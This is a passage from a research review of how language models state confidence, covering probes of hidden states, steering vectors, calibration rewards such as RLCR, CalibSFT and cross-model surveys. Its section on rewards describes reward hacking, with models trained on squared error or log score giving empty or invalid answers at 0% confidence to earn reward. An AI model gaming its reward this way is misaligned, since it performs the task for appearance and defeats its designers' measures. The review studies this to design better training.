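| Factual | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Logic | +0.09 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.18 |

Confidence stated before answering had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61. The probes did better but were far from perfect. Comparing them on AUROC is fairer than comparing them on ECE, because the probes were trained on marked answers but Kale didn't use those answers to rescale the stated confidence.

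Yang and colleagues rescaled the models' stated confidence, then compared how well it and a probe predicted each model's success rate on individual questions from seven question sets. The probe had the better Brier score on all seven sets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was better on six sets and tied on the other. The comparison may favor stated confidence, because the model could reason before giving it, while the probe used only the question. Still, the results give no sign that gpt-oss-20b has a better estimate than the one it reports.

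### What else a probe might detect

A probe can do well by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) rules this out by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the researchers had accounted for difficulty, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe might also pick up superficial features of the text. To check, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trains a comparison classifier on the words and lengths of the question and answer.

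Probes may also fail on new kinds of questions. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness generalized poorly from one dataset to another. A probe's success on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has a general internal signal of when it is likely to be right.

A probe that detects an error in an early step almost perfectly may not predict whether the final answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an early step of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The researchers had trained the probes to detect the planted error, so probes trained on wrong final answers might have done better.

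### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how the internal signal relates to the stated number. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One prompt asked only for an answer, another only for the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, and a third for both.

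Researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. The probe used the model's hidden state at the end of the answer-only prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy (grouped into bins) and explained 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions. Another probe, trained on the confidence-only prompt, explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

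The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For these two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a calibrated statement of confidence but fails to use it.

Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that a model encodes accuracy and confidence separately, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular probes can also give correlated outputs. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets. Removing all ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its explanatory power.

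This separation is partly another description of the miscalibration. If stated confidence barely varies with accuracy, a direction that predicts one well can't also predict the other well. Hidden states predicted accuracy even when the prompt didn't mention confidence, which is a more informative finding.

Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". They compared the directions for accuracy and confidence again, this time computing each as the difference between average hidden states at high and low values. Similarity reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt but fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. They suggest that solving a problem interferes with rating one's confidence in it. But the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Kale also found that stated confidence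 was usually better after answering than before.

### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model states by adding it to the hidden states while the model was writing. They first asked the model for its confidence with 11 versions of the prompt, some of which told it to be very doubtful. For each question, they took the average hidden state when the model stated more than 75% and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over all questions to get the steering vector.

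Adding or subtracting it changed the average stated confidence on MATH by a large amount:

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

A vector built from MATH questions also shifted confidence on the other three sets, though weakly in Qwen, where confidence on MMLU rose only from 58% to 69% over the same range. Vectors from the base models also shifted the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned ones, so post-training had not erased the direction.

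Miao and Ungar then used steering to improve calibration. For each MATH question, the probe predicted the model's success rate, and they chose the steering strength that would make the model state that rate on average. They compared the average of 50 stated confidences with the share of 50 answers that were right. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold reductions, although Miao and Ungar give the range as 4 to 7 in their text. SteerConf, a method that combines the confidence levels a model states under cautious and confident prompts, had an ECE between 0.195 and 0.463.

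Much of this improvement could have come from correcting the overall level of confidence. The paper also reports token probabilities, which were too high by an average of 68.5 points for Llama and had a Brier score of 0.505. A mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Subtracting 68.5 points from every score would therefore leave a Brier score of 0.505 − 0.685², or about 0.036, assuming that nearly all the errors were overestimates. The same calculation for the other models gives:

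| Model | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, steered confidence | Brier, token probabilities minus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

For Llama and Mistral, steering beats the constant correction, so the probe probably added information about individual questions. For Qwen, the constant correction is better. The constant correction has an advantage in this comparison because the constant comes from the same questions it is scored on.

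The steered model also states the probe's estimate rather than its own, and the probe was trained on graded answers. The experiment shows that the stated number is easy to control by steering the model's internal states, but not that the model could have produced the right number by itself.

### Whether confidence depends on the answer

A model's confidence should depend on the answer it is rating. Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate how this can fail with a model that gives 90% confidence both to the claim that a man was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990.

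In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer by keeping the question fixed and changing the answer. For each answer, they recorded the probabilities that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to every confidence level. They then compared these probabilities for each pair of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Most values were close to zero, and they concluded that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

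This test overstates the problem because many of the pairs consist of two wrong answers, which may deserve equally low confidence. Such pairs make up half of the total when one of four answers is right, and 80% when one of ten is right. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have many values near zero.

Another of their tests avoids this difficulty. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the models still mostly stated high confidence.

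Seo and colleagues also compared an ordinary request for confidence with one that told the model to consider its answer, and with a brief fine-tuning on TriviaQA that taught the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROCs were:

| Model and question set | Ordinary prompt | Told to consider its answer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.770 |
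| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.747 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.508 | 0.528 | 0.692 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.515 | 0.499 | 0.627 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.659 |

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the instruction lowered expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.219 to 0.214, while fine-tuning lowered it to 0.062. Fine-tuning also improved discrimination on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Accuracy hardly changed in the two models for which the paper reports it, so the training seems to have improved how they reported their confidence rather than how well they answered.

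Stated confidence isn't always independent of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. When they replaced the model's internal representation of a high-confidence answer with an average over other questions, stated confidence fell to the lowest category, the opposite of what Seo and colleagues found with padding.

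Kumaran and colleagues also traced how the answer affects the model's stated confidence. The model stores information about its confidence at the line break just after the answer and retrieves it when asked for a number. When they copied the hidden state at that line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, so model size alone can't explain the disagreement with ADVICE. Stated confidence may well depend on the answer but still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the dependence is too weak or is on the wrong features of the answer.

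### No estimate, or a failure to report it

Even a probe that predicts a model's errors well doesn't prove that the model estimates its own accuracy. Suppose a model often gets the birth years of minor actors wrong. Its hidden states show that a question is about a minor actor, and a probe trained on answers marked for correctness learns that the model usually gets such questions wrong. The model itself may never have learned that connection, in which case rewording the question is unlikely to elicit it.

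A hidden state can also contain information that doesn't affect the stated number. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from the hidden state just after the line break, but changing that state had no effect on stated confidence. *Not One Belief* describes a related experiment in which stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, but a better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain.

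No prompt can make a model report whether its answer is right if its hidden states contain no information about that. If they do contain the information but no prompt gets the model to report it, the problem is in how the model reports its confidence, which is a product of its training. Post-training needn't be the cause, since Miao and Ungar found the same gap between internal information and reported confidence in base models.

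The ADVICE results best fit a fault in how models report their confidence, because fine-tuning achieved what an instruction did not. But Seo and colleagues tried only one instruction, so another might have worked. Their models were also small, and the results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that some models already report much of what a probe can find. According to *When Words Fall Short* (2026), recent studies claim that after reinforcement learning, a model's stated confidence can outperform separately trained estimators.

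## Training models to report calibrated confidence

If models overstate their confidence because training never scored the confidence they state, scoring it should reduce the error. Several research groups have tried this by changing the reward in reinforcement learning.

### A reward for stating the true chance

The reward called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

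$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence. It is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows the calculation for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

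| Stated confidence | Expected RLCR reward | Expected binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.2375 | 0.6 |

Stating 95% costs the model about a third of its RLCR reward and none of its binary reward.

Even with the confidence term, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance.

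### Rewards that a model can game

Without the correctness term, a model could earn a higher reward by giving wrong answers. If it were scored only on squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported at 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, reported at 0% confidence, would earn a perfect 0. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

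Damani and colleagues produced this failure by taking a model they had already trained to answer accurately and continuing to train it on squared error alone. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero.

Adding the correctness term isn't enough for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, a model that is honest about an answer with a chance *p* expects

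$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This expected reward is negative for any *p* between zero and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it beats an honest attempt at any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. The squared error avoids this problem because its penalties are bounded. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule will work if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

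One experiment compared squared error and the logarithmic score as training rewards on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, though it could also give an invalid answer. With squared error, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Models don't always learn to exploit the logarithmic score this way. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the same reward caused no such collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error.

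### Results on trained and new tasks

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, some on HotpotQA and others on mathematics, with either RLCR or the usual binary reward. They removed one or both relevant passages from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested each copy on the task it was trained on and on five or six others.

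| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
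| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy by less than one point. It also improved discrimination, which uniformly lowering confidence could not have done. The improvement carried over to new tasks, though the ECE there was still large, at 0.21 or 0.25.

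The binary reward lowered ECE on the trained tasks, but only because accuracy rose. On HotpotQA, average stated confidence rose from about 93% (accuracy plus ECE) in the base model to about 100% after training. The trained model's Brier score was 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is what a model gets by stating 100% every time. On the new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the rise in confidence made ECE worse.

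In theory, a binary reward doesn't favor one stated confidence over another, so a rise of 7 points needs some other explanation. The model never stated a confidence during this training. Damani and colleagues got one afterwards by adding an unfinished sentence about confidence to the end of its response, whereas they instructed the base model to state one. This difference may explain part of the rise.

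The model trained with the binary reward had useful information about its errors on HotpotQA. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence, while the binary-reward model's own stated confidence was at chance. On mathematics, its token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.52, but a separate classifier given the model's solutions reached 0.78. These results fit the account in which a model has an estimate but doesn't report it. The mathematics results fit less well because the classifier was a trained 7B model and may have learned to check the solutions.

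Damani and colleagues also tested the effects of the reward and the prompt separately, and found that the reward mattered far more for this model and this prompt. The RLCR prompt asks the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before it states a number. When they gave this prompt to the model trained with the binary reward, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on new tasks. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the new tasks, even when they told it not to write the analysis.

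How much RLCR helps depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, it reduced OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.79 to 0.09, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.34 to 0.23. Training Qwen3-8B with the binary reward left its ECE almost unchanged at 0.36.

Even after RLCR, models can give high confidence to incompatible answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the distinct ones. Only one can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on new tasks.

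Training on one kind of task can also have side effects on others. Damani and colleagues trained one version of their model on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR on mathematics. This raised its AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. They found that it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this on non-mathematical questions brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, which repaired most of the fault that training had caused.

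### Correcting the reward model

RLCR needs a checker that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Preference training relies on reward models instead. Leng and colleagues found that these models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, and tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence levels, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence for good answers and below it for bad ones. The second keeps the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores during training, raising the score of a high-confidence answer if it is above the recent average and lowering it if it is below.

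Both corrections reduced ECE in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B compared with standard RLHF, without much loss in answer quality. Both also depend on the reward model scoring good answers above bad ones. If it scores a fluent but false answer above a clumsily written correct one, the corrected reward will train the language model to be confident in the false answer.

### Training for a stated threshold

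Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turned Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state confidence thresholds into a training method. For each mathematics problem, they chose a random threshold, put it in the prompt, and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it.

In preliminary experiments by Wu and colleagues, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with random thresholds in the prompt didn't work. The model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold. It also refused too often when wrong answers carried no penalty, so its accuracy fell below that of ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to the reward. One small model's failure in a short training run doesn't rule out the proposal, but it shows that training may not reach the optimum even when the reward has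 the right one.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the same reward as RLCR. This worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model's AUROC was 0.715 before training, 0.786 after training with a binary reward, and 0.902 with the averaged reward. GPT-5 solved 68% of the same problems, compared with 39.5% for the small model, but its AUROC was 0.706.

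The researchers also tested the model on SimpleQA, whose factual questions have little in common with its mathematical training. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't need bins.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
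| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

The small model's calibration error matches Gemini-2.5-Pro's, but it is 1.5 times Grok-4's and nearly five times GPT-5's. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as on par with both Gemini-2.5-Pro's and Grok-4's. All three larger models date from 2025.

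The match with Gemini is also less impressive than it sounds, because both models overstated their accuracy by about the same amount. Gemini's stated confidence averaged close to 100%, but it was right a little over half the time. The small model's confidence averaged about 52%, and it was right on about one question in 17. Its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

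AUROC is better evidence of what the training achieved because it doesn't depend directly on accuracy. It rose from 0.561 to 0.704 on a subject the training never covered, so some of what the model learned about judging its answers must have carried over from mathematics. But a model that is right 6% of the time and states 52% confidence hasn't learned to be calibrated on those questions, even if its confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones better. The result therefore doesn't prove, as Wu and colleagues say it does, that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge.

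The training method in this study also trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward that a response will get. With a binary reward, this prediction estimates the chance that the response is correct. On BeyondAIME, the critic's calibration error was 0.061, while the confidence stated by a model trained with the same reward had an error of 0.560. Binary rewards therefore contain enough information to train a well-calibrated estimator, but they don't require the model to state the estimate. On SimpleQA, the critic's calibration error was 0.665, so it was well calibrated only on the kind of problem it was trained on.

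Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a separate confidence for each step of a solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. In one version, the lowest step confidence was used as the confidence in the answer, which encouraged the model to find the weakest step. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 to 0.788. It rose only to 0.741 when the step confidences were multiplied together instead. Multiplying lets a model be overconfident in every step and still report low confidence in the answer, since ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%.

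### The same formats with and without training

To compare prompting and training fairly, a study should ask for confidence in the same way before and after training. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) does this with three formats. The first asks for an answer and a confidence, and the second asks for two guesses with a probability for each. The third asks for every plausible answer, with probabilities that add up to 100%. For open questions, the third format includes "none of the above" because the model can't list everything. The researchers then trained a copy of the model with RLCR in each format.

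The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The multiple-choice questions came from two medical exams and MMLU-Pro, and the open-ended ones from HotpotQA and a set of clinical cases.

| Questions | Format | ECE, prompt only | ECE, after RLCR | AUROC, prompt only | AUROC, after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One answer | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.658 | 0.624 |
| Multiple choice | Two guesses | 0.393 | 0.261 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
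| Multiple choice | Full distribution | 0.202 | 0.180 | 0.670 | 0.705 |
| Open | One answer | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.645 | 0.742 |
| Open | Two guesses | 0.570 | 0.153 | 0.640 | 0.752 |
| Open | Full distribution | 0.331 | 0.093 | 0.681 | 0.748 |

On multiple-choice questions, asking for a distribution reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than training did. The untrained model with that prompt had an ECE of 0.202, while the model trained to give a single confidence had 0.318. Training the model to give a distribution lowered ECE only to 0.180. If prompting can fix miscalibration, we would expect a reward for calibration to add little to the best prompt, as happened here.

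On open questions, by contrast, training with the simplest format gave a lower ECE (0.254) than the best prompt did without training (0.331), and training with the best prompt gave 0.093. Training also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.11, whereas the best prompt raised it by less than 0.04. Developers who can do both should, since the best format still had the lowest ECE after training. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that models have trouble discovering a better way to reason about their confidence through reinforcement learning alone.

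Much of the distribution prompt's benefit seems to come from requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. Without that requirement, ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.202 to 0.391. Dividing each of the resulting numbers by their total then lowered ECE to 0.145, below the original 0.202. However, the distributions the model produced under the original prompt had a slightly better AUROC (0.670 against 0.645).

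The Brier score is another reason for caution. With the distribution prompt alone, it was 0.247 on multiple-choice questions. The model got 54.5% of them right, so it would have scored 0.248 or lower by stating its accuracy on each exam as its confidence in every answer. For this small model, the prompt corrected the overall level of confidence but did very little to help readers decide which answers to trust.

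The prompt produced more informative confidence scores in a larger model, GPT-4.1, where it reduced ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.263 to 0.136 and raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760. That improvement in discrimination, without additional training, is among the better evidence for the prompting view. Wang, Ma and Liu didn't train GPT-4.1, so it isn't known how much a calibration reward would have added.

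The benefit didn't carry over to mathematics, however. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did worse when it had to consider several answers:

| Format | Accuracy, prompt only | ECE, prompt only | Accuracy, after RLCR | ECE, after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 73.4% | 0.239 | 73.7% | 0.229 |
| Two guesses | 68.4% | 0.281 | 72.9% | 0.201 |
| Full distribution | 67.0% | 0.305 | 74.0% | 0.205 |

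Wang, Ma and Liu explain that a model usually works through a mathematics problem to a single result and has no natural list of alternatives. Training restored the lost accuracy and made the distribution format slightly better calibrated than the simple one. A user relying on prompts would instead have to know which format suits each kind of question.

### When the model almost never states low confidence

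Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, and most models rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues, who found that fewer than 5% of the confidences stated by three open models were below one half, examined how this affects RLCR.

They treat each possible confidence level *i* as an option that the model chooses with probability π*ᵢ*. If *uᵢ* is the expected reward for stating that level and *J* is the average reward over all levels, then the gradient for that level's logit (the raw score that determines its probability) is

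$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The gradient determines how far one training step moves a confidence level's logit, and it contains π*ᵢ*, the probability that the model states that level. If the model almost never states a level, that level's logit hardly moves, even if the level would be a good one to state.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 samples and 30% in the other. The average reward for stating 95% is 0.65², or about 0.42, lower than for stating 30%. The gradient toward stating 30% is then about 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.004. If the model stated the two levels equally often, the gradient would be about 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.106, or 25 times as large. With eight sampled responses per question, as in this study, there is also only an 8% chance that any of them states 30%.

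The argument shows that learning will start slowly, not that it will fail, because the gradient grows as the model becomes more likely to state 30%. Damani and colleagues' trained model used the whole range of confidence levels on HotpotQA, even though the base model's confidence had averaged about 93%. They sampled 32 responses per question and had removed relevant passages from many questions, both of which probably made low confidence easier for the model to discover.

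When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR and two similar methods, its calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. They conclude that the model shifts between a few high confidence values to get the average right and doesn't learn to tell which answers are right.

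The paper's test results don't support so strong a conclusion. On eight mathematics tests, RLCR raised the average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. The difference may come from the choice of training questions, because the procedure used only those that the model got right some of the time. Tests also contain questions that a model always or never solves, which make it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones.

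Discrimination stayed poor on some tests. On MinervaMath, a set of difficult quantitative problems, AUROC rose only from 0.608 to 0.616. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower there than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Together with the ECEs of 0.231 on MinervaMath and 0.075 on MATH-500, these figures imply an average confidence of about 75% on MinervaMath, where the model was right 52% of the time, and about 84% on MATH-500, where it was right 91% of the time. The model had become underconfident on the easy test but was still overconfident on the hard one, much as if a prompt had told it to lower its confidence on every question.

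Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and replace the confidence stated in each with a target. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The targets average 60% over all the responses, so they are calibrated for the question as a whole.

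They then choose equal numbers of examples for each of 100 target confidence levels, so that the model sees low confidence as often as high confidence in training. The model learns to report confidence from every example, but learns reasoning only from examples with correct answers. The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests and eight sets of general questions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
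|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Binary reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Supervised tuning (CalibSFT) alone matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics and had lower ECE on general questions, but discrimination on general questions was worse than in the released model. CalibSFT followed by RLCR was best on every measure. On MinervaMath, it raised AUROC from 0.616 to 0.730 and roughly halved ECE compared with RLCR alone. This supports the idea that the narrow range of starting confidence had limited RLCR, although the extra stage also trained the model directly on which answers were right.

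CalibSFT's training used equal numbers of high- and low-confidence examples, which made calibration worse on easy questions. On GSM8K, where the model is right about 94% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306 because the model reported low confidence too often. Training with RLCR afterwards lowered ECE to 0.028. Across five reinforcement learning methods and 16 tests, starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 cases.

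### Inferring the cause from the cure

These experiments show that changing the training objective can make a model's reported confidence much more accurate without improving its answers. On HotpotQA, the copies trained with RLCR and with the binary reward were almost equally accurate, but their ECEs were 0.03 and 0.37, respectively. This counts against a strict form of the capability view, in which better calibration requires a more capable model.

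RLCR's success does not show that the old objective caused the overconfidence. Rescaling also removes most of the ECE in many models, and nobody thinks that a lack of rescaling made them overconfident. RLCR would lower a model's stated confidence in the same way whether the model had learned to state 95% from human text, a biased reward model, or a badly worded prompt.

Comparisons with the models before binary-reward training are more useful for finding the cause. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' base model stated an average confidence of about 93% before reinforcement learning, so the binary reward could account for only about the last 7 points. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence on mathematics of about 94% for the released Qwen3-8B and about 96% for the copy trained with a binary reward. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so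 its figure doesn't separate the effects of the earlier training stages.

In both cases, most of the overconfidence preceded the reward that researchers usually blame for it. That fits the weaker form of the training view, in which a model learns early in training to state high confidence and no later stage trains it to stop.

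## Calibration across models of different capability

If models became better calibrated as they became more capable, the choice between training and prompting would matter less with each generation. Researchers test whether this happens by asking many models the same questions and comparing the confidence of stronger and weaker ones. The table lists six such surveys, including *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering models from six AI labs.

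| Survey | Models and questions | Kind of confidence | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 commercial models, 200 private multiple-choice questions | Stated, 0 to 100 | Better Brier scores, less regular gains in ECE |
| *The Illusion of Certainty* | 12 commercial and open models, chemistry questions | Stated, 0 to 1 | Lower ECE, but almost the same stated confidence |
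| Moore | 11 commercial and open models, six question sets | Stated, 0 to 1 | Reasoning models much better calibrated than chat models when predicting lifespans, with similar accuracy |
| *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* | 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, ARC and TruthfulQA | Stated, 0 to 100 | Lower ECE, because accuracy rises |
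| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trivia and mathematics | Agreement among 50 samples | No change in base models that answer directly |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Models from six labs, questions with clean or buried evidence | Stated, 0 to 100 | Large differences between leading models |

The surveys that asked models for a numerical confidence mostly agree that stronger models score better. They disagree about whether this is because stronger models judge their own answers better or because they are right more often. Two of the surveys reach opposite results for the same Google model.

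### ConfidenceBench

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so they wouldn't end up in training data. A quarter involve picturing a physical scene, a quarter need exact calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest have answers a model can't know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

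ffrench-Constant and colleagues put the questions to each model three times and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The last column of the table shows the Brier score that each would have got by stating their own overall accuracy every time, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

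| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
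| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
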